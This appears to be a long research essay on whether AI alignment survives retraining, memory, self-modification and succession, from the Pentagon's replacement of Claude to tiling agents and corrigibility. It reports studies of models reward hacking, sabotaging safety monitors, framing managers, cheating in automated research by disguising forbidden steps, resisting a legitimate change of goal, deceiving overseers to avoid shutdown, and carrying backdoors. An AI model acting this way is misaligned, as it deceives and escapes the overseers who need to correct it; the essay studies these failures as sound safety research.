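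Adopting a technology gets harder to reverse as people form routines and make plans that depend on it. Jedlička notes that societies often become locked into a technology more because of sunk costs, habits and the need to coordinate than because it is the best one available. A firm might replace its accounting software in a few months, but a tax authority replacing its software would also have to deal with every employer and bank whose systems connect to its own.

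The US Department of Defense's experience shows that replacing an AI system can be slow. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that, after a dispute over limits on military use, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department in March 2026 to stop using Anthropic's models within six months. Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, and staff used it for work ranging from analysing information to planning operations. The head of one contractor said that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff went back to searching large datasets with Excel. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, swapping one model for another takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer.

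By September the department was close to finishing. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the department was also introducing other advanced models adapted for military use. So a determined state can change AI suppliers fairly quickly. But the department did not show that it could do without AI, as it would have to if the problem were AI itself rather than one company.

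That requires a working alternative. Gans worries that by the time a design proves harmful, developers may have neglected every other design for too long to switch, so he wants governments to fund several. To guard against replacement, governments would also have to keep paying people who can do the work. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) lists other things that keep a public body's options open, such as being able to move its data elsewhere at a reasonable cost, and acknowledges that they cost money. It also says complaints should reach someone with the power to change a contract or withdraw a system. An advisory panel can't correct anything unless its findings reach such a person.

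The economic models make reversing adoption look simpler than it is. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a sector's chance of getting stuck with AI is the same after one year of use as after thirty, although dependence usually grows. If that chance rose with use, the best time to reconsider would be early, when there is the least evidence. The models also leave out rival countries that might press ahead with adoption.

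Most importantly for replacement, all three assume a government or regulator that remains free to act on what it learns. Gradual disempowerment could take that freedom away. A government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies, and relies on them to run its tax system, might see clear evidence of harm and be unable to act. It would be much better able to act if it had set the conditions for withdrawing AI, and tested whether it could, before letting its last tax inspectors go.

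## Does alignment last in systems that keep changing?

A government that can withdraw an AI system still has to notice when it should. It will normally test the system before relying on it, but the results apply only to the version tested, in situations like those in the test. If a system answers 1,000 questions without giving a harmful answer, we can be fairly confident that it would answer fewer than 3 in 1,000 similar questions harmfully. If the developer retrains the system a week later, that may no longer be true.

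Alignment stability means that a system which is aligned now stays aligned as it changes. Four kinds of change could undermine it:

- Developers or customers train the system further.
- The system works on long tasks or builds up a memory, and its own past affects what it does next.
- The system modifies itself, for example by setting its own training tasks or writing its own tools.
- Developers train another model on the system's output, and that model picks up its traits.

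### Further training

Companies often adapt a model to their needs by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data or tasks. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) warned that this can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training, even when the new data are harmless. Harmful data do more damage. According to *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), the same research found that as few as 10 harmful examples could make attacks on a model succeed over 90% of the time, while the model kept its general abilities.

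Those experiments used models that are now several generations old, but the problem has reappeared in a newer type. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) describes training three audio models on harmless recordings. The success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) rose from less than 10% to as much as 87%. The researchers had filtered the recordings by how close they were to harmful material, so an ordinary dataset would probably do less damage.

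A model that stops refusing harmful requests is easier to misuse, but it hasn't necessarily acquired aims of its own. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe a more disturbing result, which they had first reported a year earlier. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), the altered model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. Some of these answers included the claim that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues call this "emergent misalignment".

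The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. They repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, using 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code to separate the effect of the flaws from the effect of fine-tuning in general. In the sentence about betrayal, the secure version of DeepSeek-V3.1 had the speaker end the friendship, while the insecure version had the speaker threaten the friend with a gun.

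GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only 2 of the 12 open models did so consistently. Those two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, each have more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). On a ten-point scale of alignment, DeepSeek's insecure version scored 3.1 to 4.4 points below its secure version, and Qwen's scored about 1 point below. Three other models became misaligned in only one of two training runs.

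The misalignment also came late. In one run, DeepSeek had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of 40 training steps, and its alignment deteriorated only after that. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, stopping early avoided it while preserving at least 90% of what the model had learned. This is good news for a company that watches for the problem, but "avoided" means that the tests found no statistically significant difference. On prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early-stopped DeepSeek did about as well as the version trained on secure code, while the early-stopped Qwen behaved much like the fully trained one.

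Newer models may be less susceptible. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open models and finds the smallest effect in the two newest, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B. But the training method may simply have had little effect on Qwen3.8, and both models are far below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment. The largest commercial models of 2026 could be more susceptible or less.

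It's also unclear how lasting the damage is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples seemed to realign a model almost immediately, but much of this effect depended on the lengths of the answers in the training data. Once the researchers corrected for length, they could make models misaligned, realign them and make them misaligned again. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), four models with different early training all became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including one whose early training included extra material about well-behaved AI.

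### When a model learns to cheat

Betley and colleagues deliberately taught a model bad behaviour, which a careful company would avoid, but developers can also do this by accident. During reinforcement learning, a model may learn to earn the reward without doing the task, as the agent in the racing game did. This is called "reward hacking". In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on the company's real coding exercises became misaligned more broadly. Some sabotaged safety research or reasoned about harmful goals.

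Outsiders can't repeat that experiment exactly, because Anthropic hasn't released Claude's weights or the details of its training. Golechha, Black and Bloom therefore built an open version at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and described it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They gave four models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families programming problems with exploitable tests. For instance, a program could exit with a success signal before the tests ran. In one version, the instructions described the tricks and told the models not to use them, but all four still learned to use them under most settings.

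Misalignment followed less reliably. One test casts the model as a trading assistant whose programme will expand if another human manager is caught breaking the rules, and checks whether it invents a violation. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model did so in 27% of trials, but its average across all the misalignment tests was only 6.4%. A smaller Olmo model that had learned the tricks from documents framed the manager in 65% of trials and averaged 12.8%, although a version that had no chance to cheat also became somewhat more misaligned. The largest GPT-OSS model barely changed. Nobody can yet predict which models will become misaligned in this way.

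In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a stronger effect in Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 model. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so honest solutions would fail and cheating was rewarded. The model became clearly more misaligned only in the runs where it learned to cheat.

They next tried to protect the model before the coding exercises by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. They hoped it would no longer associate cheating with being bad. The model seemed to accept the idea. It endorsed reward hacking when asked directly, defended it in debates and approved of examples of its own cheating. But after the coding exercises, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 in different runs on a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models without this preparation.

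An examiner who questioned the model before the coding exercises could easily have concluded that the preparation had worked. The model's answers at that point were a poor guide to how further training would change it. The one warning sign was that the documents had already made the model somewhat more willing to sabotage a monitoring system.

### Long tasks

Goal drift occurs when the aims a system acts on change over time without anyone deciding to change them. It can also happen to an AI agent without retraining. Each step the agent takes adds to the text it works from, and after hundreds of steps its original instructions may be a tiny part of that text.

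In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured goal drift with a simulated investment fund. They told an agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in, and arranged the stocks so that it couldn't do both. News articles and emails from clients then pushed it towards the other goal. If an agent put 80% of its money into stocks that served its assigned goal without this pressure and 60% with it, its drift score was 0.2.

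All four models drifted when the instructions merely stated the goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Adding that this was the agent's only goal removed most of the drift. In a harder version, agents were told to pursue profits for a while as a means of cutting emissions later. GPT-4o mini had trouble switching back after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put new money into the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some over 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, although in the hardest runs it failed to sell a few that it already held.

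Arike and colleagues suspect that the agents were copying their own past behaviour. Replacing the earlier phase with equally long filler text caused much less drift, but replacing the agent's earlier replies with nonsense caused a lot. They call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

A year later, *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) ran the simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted under pressure over 30 steps. This is some of the best evidence that stronger models can be more stable, at least over a task of that length.

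The newer models' improvement didn't always hold when they took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already been mismanaging for 30 steps. Several kept mismanaging it in the same way. Some apparently recognised the right goal but failed to sell the wrong stocks. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the different versions of the test. Companies that replace an old agent with a better one halfway through a project might therefore pass on the old one's mistakes.

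Menon and colleagues also tested whether agents would accept a legitimate change of goal. After an agent had spent 15 steps maximising profits, they rewrote its instructions to make minimising emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profits, while the GPT models, the Gemini models and the version of Claude that reasons before answering switched. So a model can fail by sticking too firmly to its original goal. People need AI systems to resist pressure from a pushy client, but they also need them to be corrigible, meaning ready to let humans correct, retrain or shut them down.

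### Accumulated memory

Many agents keep notes on past tasks and consult them later. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave a coding agent three rounds of ordinary programming problems and let it write down the strategies that had worked. The weights of its underlying model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, did not change. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before the exercise, but only 54.4% when it had its notes. The share of requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

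The notes contained programming lessons and didn't mention helping criminals. Shao and colleagues think the agent relied too heavily on past experience without considering whether it applied. Telling the agent to treat the notes as reference material and make its own decision raised its refusal rate to 66.9%, recovering just over a quarter of the loss.

An agent can also learn from its memories to please people instead of helping them. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 sets of memories in which certain actions had earned good ratings. One medical agent, whose memories showed reassurance being rated well, advised a patient who had been shot to breathe deeply. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro acted against the interests of users or their employers in more than 60% of cases, but never did so without the memories. The researchers designed the memories to mislead, so the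 60% figure is not an estimate of how often this would happen in practice.

A less contrived simulation shows how suddenly alignment might fail. A customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, which would have given anyone monitoring it good reason to trust it. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings. By round 60 its safety score had collapsed.

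Agents that become less safe as they learn may not recover by themselves. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents doing simulated household tasks became much easier to lead into harmful actions soon after they started learning from experience. This effect then levelled off, but no agent returned to its original safety, and in runs of more than 800 steps safety continued to decline.

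### Systems that change themselves

Developers have less opportunity to check what an AI system is learning when it trains itself. Shao and colleagues tested several such systems. In one of them, Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. Over 200 training steps, the share of harmful requests it answered safely fell, although its training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Brief safety training afterwards raised that share only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level.

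That is a weak repair, but the researchers described the safety training as lightweight, and the model was small, with 7 billion parameters. Absolute-Zero also started from a base model, which hasn't had the safety training that commercial chatbots get, so it had less alignment to lose than they do, and its alignment was perhaps less secure.

Another system, SEAgent, learns to use a computer by setting itself tasks based on its recent failures. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that SEAgent completed 39.5% of a set of unsafe tasks before this training and 55.3% afterwards. After training, it also clicked on phishing websites, which it had previously avoided.

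A system can also become less safe by reorganising its work. Shao and colleagues had a program search for the best way to organise a coding agent, scoring each arrangement only on how well it solved problems. The winner was a seemingly harmless arrangement that generated three solutions and combined them into a final answer. When the request was for malicious code, the final step tended to favour the most detailed solution, which was often the most dangerous. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

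Something similar happened with tools. An agent wrote a program that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then used the same program on medical records, where the ages and postcodes it left in could still identify people. Across 25 pairs of tasks and eight leading models, agents created or reused tools unsafely about 65% of the time. These last results mostly show carelessness, which matters a great deal to a hospital, but they are not evidence that self-modifying systems come to want power.

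### Models trained on other models' output

Developers often train one model (the "student") on text produced by another (the "teacher"), which is called distillation. The student can copy bad behaviour from the text, and *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that it can also pick up traits that the text doesn't mention. A teacher that liked owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misalignment could spread in the same way.

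If this happened widely, filtering the training data wouldn't be enough, because a filter would find nothing in a list of numbers. But *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that the effect doesn't appear when teacher and student come from different original models. A company that built its next model from scratch might therefore avoid it. Cloud and colleagues also acknowledge that most of the traits they tested were simple, such as a favourite animal or tree, according to Nature Asia.

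In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) confirmed the original claims in open models, but the effect varied in strength between traits and tasks, and one model showed almost none. They couldn't repeat the original experiments on OpenAI's GPT-4 models because the company no longer offers the fine-tuning they required.

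Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, are more sceptical. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. The researchers found that the effect was strongest when the add-on was of medium size and disappeared when they trained all of the weights. It also depended on the exact wording of the instructions. After training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model, one student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 13% without them, compared with 9% before training.

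This makes subliminal learning look like a poor way for one generation of AI to pass its values to the next, since developers generally adjust all of a new model's weights, but it doesn't settle the matter. Nief and colleagues studied preferences for things like animals, trees and bands, while *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that learned skills and backdoors (behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger is present) can spread too. The transfer was strong in some settings and weak in others. The researchers don't know why, and they did not test complex kinds of misalignment.

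*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes perhaps the most relevant experiment for replacement by successors. A safe model produced safe answers while receiving an extra, harmless cue. The researchers trained the model on those answers, then repeated the process with the newly trained model as the teacher. Over successive rounds, the model became more misaligned and eventually responded to harmful requests that it had originally refused. The researchers also got this result using only harmless prompts, but they had found those prompts with a method designed to search for prompts that would cause misalignment. Developers might therefore run many rounds of ordinary training without encountering such prompts.

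### From a few rounds to many generations

People who worry about replacement have in mind AI systems that change for years or decades, with each generation helping to build the next. The experiments are much smaller. Schreiber and Goldstein's models trained for about 40 steps, Menon and colleagues' agents worked through a few dozen simulated quarters, and the coding agent collected notes for three rounds. Research on subliminal learning has mostly studied a single round of distillation, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* suggests testing whether traits persist through several. Lo and Zhao's simulated lineages, by contrast, typically took hundreds of AI generations to approach their long-run level of alignment.

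The curves have different shapes, so we can't fill that gap by extending them. Safety declined steadily in Absolute-Zero, collapsed within ten rounds in the customer-service agent, and fell quickly before levelling off in the household agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted heavily when its instructions merely stated a profit goal, but hardly at all when they stressed the goal.

More importantly, most of these experiments leave out the developers, who would normally test each new version and correct what they found. Suppose that each generation adds one percentage point of misaligned behaviour, and that developers then remove some fraction of everything that has built up:

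| Share removed each time | Misaligned behaviour after 1 generation | After 50 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.5% | 1% |
| A tenth | 0.9% | 9% |
| None | 1% | 50% |

The three cases are almost impossible to tell apart after one generation. In a test with 720 answers, the number Schreiber and Goldstein collected from each model, about four answers would be bad in the best case and seven in the worst, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But after 50 generations, one system still behaves nearly as well as it did at the start, while another misbehaves half the time.

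Developers can also correct only the faults they find. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) cites an experiment called Sleeper Agents, in which researchers planted backdoors in models and found that they could survive safety training. Nobody has shown that such a backdoor would arise by itself, but the experiment suggests that a fault might persist through several rounds of correction if the tests never triggered it.

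Commercial models provide a little evidence about how alignment changes across real generations. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared earlier and later releases from four model families. Attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 8% more often with the later GPT models and 10% more often with the later Claude models, but 7% less often with Pixtral and 5% less often with Qwen. Even after getting worse, Claude gave the least harmful answers of the four. These results don't show a general decline, but comparing one release with the next couldn't reveal a slow one.

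Some of the experiments used older models, which adds to the uncertainty. Researchers have tested emergent misalignment most thoroughly, including in small models from 2026, which showed little of it. The 2026 experiments on reward hacking by Golechha's and Jose's teams used models from 2024 and 2025, as did Menon and colleagues' study of goal drift. Researchers also began the experiments on emergent misalignment and backdoors by deliberately teaching a model to misbehave. These experiments show that such changes are possible, but are much weaker evidence of how often they would happen in a company trying to avoid them.

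*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* treats it as an open question whether a system can stay safe through repeated cycles of self-modification when humans have no input into its goals, feedback, updates or actions. Anthropic says people still direct the work on new Claude models, so we can't yet learn from successive Claude models whether safety lasts without human input.

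## How could alignment be kept across updates and successors?

In most of the experiments on changing systems, people made the changes, with developers retraining a model or researchers planting misleading memories. A more capable system might choose its own changes, and in theory it would choose ones that preserve its goals, as Omohundro expected. A system that wants to cure malaria would cure fewer people if it changed its goal to winning at chess, so it has a reason not to change. By the same reasoning, an aligned system should want to stay aligned and to build aligned successors.

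### Choosing not to change

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this argument holds. In their example, an AI agent is supposed to win at chess but finds a bug that lets it rewrite its own goal, so that every possible outcome gets full marks. Suppose it wins 60% of its games now and would win none after the rewrite, because it would stop trying. Whether it goes ahead depends on how it evaluates the future:

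| How the agent evaluates the rewrite | Score without it | Score with it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the goal it will have afterwards | 0.6 | 1 | Rewrites its goal |
| By its present goal, assuming it will play as before | 0.6 | 0.6 | Indifferent, so it may rewrite its goal by accident |
| By its present goal, correctly predicting how it will play | 0.6 | 0 | Keeps its goal |

Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent will make only harmless changes to itself if it correctly predicts its later behaviour and judges that behaviour by its current goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion for agents that modify themselves only when they gain by it. Neither result rules out all cheating. A chess-playing agent could keep its goal and still tamper with the chess program so that it reported wins that never happened.

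A bigger problem is that such an agent protects its goals even if they are wrong. It has reason to resist developers who try to correct a mistake in them. Even if it was designed to adjust its goals as it learns what people value, it has reason to switch that learning off, because any adjustment would be a loss by the standard of its present goals.

The proof also assumes that the agent always picks the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop that assumption. Their agents care less about rewards that are further off, so that a reward is worth only a fraction *γ* as much with each step of delay. If an agent's choices can fall short of the best by an amount *ε*, and it is free to modify itself, its loss by step *t* can reach

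*ε*/*γ*^(*t*−1)

up to the most it could have gained. If *γ* is 0.9, a loss 50 steps away counts for only half a percent of its full size today, so a mistake that looks tiny now can do great damage later. With an *ε* of 0.01, the agent could be losing about a fifth of everything attainable after 50 steps, and all of it after 67. By contrast, an agent that chose perfectly but whose values were wrong by the same amount would lose at most 2%, and the loss wouldn't grow.

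These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do so badly. They also leave out humans who might correct the agent. But every real system makes mistakes, so we can't rely on Omohundro's argument to show that one will stay aligned. The argument also applies only to changes the agent chooses. A model that wants to keep its goals could still lose them when a customer fine-tunes it on bad data.

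### Vouching for a successor

An AI system that designs its successor needs a way to know that the successor will behave well. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A property "tiles" if each version of an agent passes it on to the next. The agents in the paper take an action only when they can prove that it meets their standards.

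Imagine a computer that controls a dam and opens a gate only after proving, from fixed axioms and rules, that it is safe to do so. It designs a faster computer that uses the same axioms and rules. It can't check all the new computer's decisions in advance, since the new one is supposed to handle cases that the old one can't. So it has to reason in general terms:

1. The new computer will open a gate only if it has proved that this is safe.
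2. Whatever the axioms and rules prove is true.
3. Therefore, whenever the new computer opens a gate, it is safe.

Step 2 looks harmless, because the old computer already relies on the same axioms and rules for everything it does. But it can't prove step 2. The obstacle is a theorem by the logician Martin Löb about any system of proof that can handle ordinary arithmetic:

If the system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can prove *P*.

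If a system could prove that all its own proofs are correct, it could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1 is true". By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that 0 = 1. So no consistent system can prove that all its own proofs are correct. It can do this only for proofs of statements it can already prove, which means the old computer could approve only the gate decisions it could work out itself.

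The old computer could verify a successor with weaker axioms. But that system's own successor would need still weaker axioms, and people who want better AI don't want each generation to be weaker than the last.

Researchers have found ways around the obstacle in special cases. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that some proof-based agents can approve successors like themselves if their environment has a particular, well-behaved structure. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They prove that certain agents that reason this way never strictly prefer to modify themselves. However, one of their proofs assumes that the agent's separate decisions never work against one another, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". They also say that such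 theorems are far from giving much practical advice.

Löb's theorem doesn't stop anyone from training a successor to today's language models, because these models don't act on proofs and developers approve new ones on the basis of tests. But if each AI system can be only fairly confident in its successor, the first system's confidence in later ones falls with each generation.

### The conflict with correction

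If AI systems did become good at preserving their goals, it would be harder to fix the goals that were wrong. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, want a system that does four things:

- It lets its developers alter it or switch it off, and preferably helps them.
- It doesn't deceive or manipulate them.
- It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault.
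- It preserves people's ability to correct it, and builds only successors that are corrigible too.

It is hard to design even an off switch that a capable agent won't interfere with. Suppose an agent earns 10 points if it finishes its work, and there is a 20% chance that its developers will switch it off first. It can deceive them into leaving it running without losing any points. If a shutdown earns nothing, the agent averages 8 points by being honest and 10 by deceiving them. If the developers instead award 20 points for a shutdown, the agent does best by getting them to switch it off, perhaps by doing something alarming. A shutdown must earn exactly 10 points for the agent to have no reason to interfere either way.

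Even an agent that is indifferent to its off switch may have little reason to keep the switch working or to build one into its successors. Soares and colleagues could not show that any design they considered met all their conditions. They also reject simply penalising deception, because an agent that still gains by misleading people has reason to look for methods the penalty doesn't cover.

Paul Christiano is more hopeful. He has argued that a sufficiently corrigible system will tend to become more corrigible, because people want it to and the system helps them find and fix its faults. Developers would then only have to get alignment close enough for the system to help with the rest, rather than get it exactly right or preserve it perfectly.

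Christiano's argument is plausible for some faults but not for others. An office assistant who often misfiles letters but always admits it will probably improve. But if she is slightly inclined to hide her mistakes, she may get worse while seeming to improve, because her employer can correct only the mistakes he finds out about. The argument works only while systems continue to notice and reveal their faults.

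Max Harms proposes making corrigibility an AI system's only goal, since any other goal could give it a reason to resist correction. According to Robert Wiblin's interview with him, essentially no experiments have followed. In Menon and colleagues' simulated investment fund, two of the models kept pursuing their old goal after a legitimate change of goal. Developers therefore can't take corrigibility for granted, though nobody had trained those models to put it first.

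### What should stay the same?

If developers made an AI system's values permanent, they would also lock in their own moral mistakes, and people today presumably have some they don't recognize. In 1800 British law still allowed the slave trade, and few people thought women should vote. If machines with the values of that time had run the courts and schools ever since, without their values changing, that law and the opposition to women voting would have been much harder to change.

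Developers could instead try to keep each new version obedient. Nayebi (2026) describes corrigibility as a more neutral aim than specifying everything humans value, and it leaves people free to change their minds. But a perfectly obedient system would obey a dictator just as it would a parliament. Obedience would also protect people less if, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, they came to depend on AI so heavily that they could no longer judge what to ask for.

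A third possibility is to fix the procedure for revising values, somewhat as constitutions do. The United States Congress can change an ordinary law by a simple majority, but a constitutional amendment normally needs two thirds of both houses and three quarters of the states. An AI system could likewise treat its current values as provisional and follow a fixed procedure by which people revise them. Following the procedure would have to be its real goal. Otherwise, as Everitt and colleagues describe, it would have a reason to protect its current values and stop learning.

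But a mistake in the procedure could be as permanent as a mistake in the values. Soares and colleagues imagine a system designed to find out what gives people the most inner satisfaction and provide it. It would consider evidence about whether opiates or stimulants worked better, but would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

It therefore seems wisest to make only a few modest properties permanent. A system should be honest with the people overseeing it, accept their corrections, and pass both traits on to its successors. People could then still correct mistakes in almost anything else. They would also have to decide who may make the corrections, which is a political question.

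### Checking every version

Nobody knows how to guarantee that a model will stay aligned through updates, so developers have to train it to be aligned and then check that the alignment lasts. Stopping fine-tuning early can help, but a model whose good behaviour survived the full training would be better. To find one, researchers could give the same further training to two models that behave equally well today and see which keeps its good behaviour longer. Ordinary safety tests can't reveal this difference because they measure only how a model behaves now.

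Developers can also look for changes inside a model. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and researchers have found that some tendencies, such as refusing a request, correspond to a particular pattern in those numbers. By tracking this pattern across versions, developers might detect a change before it shows up in the model's answers. But further training can alter how a model represents things as well as what it does, so a detector built for one version may fail on the next. Developers would have to retest the detector after every update, using known examples of good and bad behaviour.

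The simplest precaution is to run the same behavioural tests after each update, but small changes are hard to detect. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of test cases. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise to 2%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a company needs about 2,300 answers from each version. To notice a rise to 1.1%, it needs more than 160,000. Yet ten rises of that size add up to a full percentage point. The company should therefore compare each version with the original as well as with the previous one, because otherwise it could approve every update and still end up with a much worse model.

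### AI systems as alignment researchers

Checking and repairing every version takes a lot of work, and AI systems might do some of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) at Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known problems in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The problems included deception, flattery, reward hacking and obeying harmful requests.

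For each problem, other AI agents first surveyed the research literature. Five copies of the researcher agent then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings. The agents weren't allowed to train on the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

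Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the model's original performance and a perfect one. They combined results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which rewards improvement on all of them. For instance, a method that closed 64% of the gap on one of two benchmarks and 1% on the other would score only 8%. They also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

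The top-scoring method for each problem also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held when Chen and colleagues applied the methods they had selected to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the improved models did better than the originals in almost every comparison.

For comparison, 28 human safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven of the problems. The best AI method beat the best human method on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans had one attempt and couldn't see their results, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. They also started 30 AI runs from human ideas, which did no better than 30 runs in which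 the agents chose their own direction.

In the experiment most relevant to successors, a weaker model had to align a stronger one, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on a general capability index (158 against 156). The early version had received some initial training related to alignment, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best had only about 2,400 examples and gave the model an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

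This is impressive, but the score covers only the ten problems Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, and it comes from the same kind of audit the researchers used to pick the winner. More importantly for alignment stability, they didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Some failures may also emerge only during work that lasts for days, which would make each attempted fix much slower to test.

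AI agents that do research can also cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score, but in others it imitated the format of a test or disguised a forbidden step. None of the cheating produced a method that the paper reports as a success, but the monitors were also Claude Opus 4.8, so they may have missed tricks that the model is bad at recognising. The researchers warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection could manipulate the evaluation itself.

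Automated research also does little about problems that nobody has thought to measure. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on the histories of earlier AI generations to predict new failures in the next one. That could give developers time to write a test for a failure before it causes harm.

### A chain of models

Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 is one step in the kind of chain people worry about, in which each AI system shapes a more capable one. Researchers could study the long-run danger directly by building a longer chain and measuring alignment at every step. They would align the first model themselves. That model would then write and select the training examples for the second, the second would do the same for the third, and so on. Each new model would start from the same unaligned base model, so it could get its alignment only from its predecessor.

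After each link, the researchers would give the new model a large set of tests that no model in the chain had seen. The tests should cover honesty, harmful requests and corrigibility, including whether the model tries to make its successor harder to correct. The researchers would decide in advance how much loss of alignment they could tolerate at each link.

That amount has to be very small. If every model keeps 99% of its predecessor's alignment score, the share left after 100 generations is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%:

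| Share kept at each link | After 10 generations | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

The same arithmetic applies to the chance of an outright failure. If each successor has a 99% chance of being safe when its predecessor was safe, the chance that the first 100 are all safe is 37%. At Lo and Zhao's rate of one AI generation every three months to a year, 100 generations would take 25 to 100 years.

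To keep 90% of the original alignment after 100 generations, each generation can lose only about 0.1%. The researchers couldn't reliably detect such a small loss in one generation, so their stopping rule should depend on the total loss since the first model. Suppose the first model behaves well in 99% of tests. If each generation loses 1%, the failure rate roughly doubles in one generation, and 2,300 answers from each model would probably be enough to detect this. If each generation loses 0.1%, the same increase takes ten generations.

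The researchers might stop the chain when the total loss exceeds the tolerated amount by more than chance can explain, and return to the last model that passed. If the test has a 5% risk of a false alarm at each generation, they should expect about five false alarms in 100 generations, so they should repeat the test with more questions before abandoning the chain. But they should stop immediately if a model hides a backdoor in its successor's training data.

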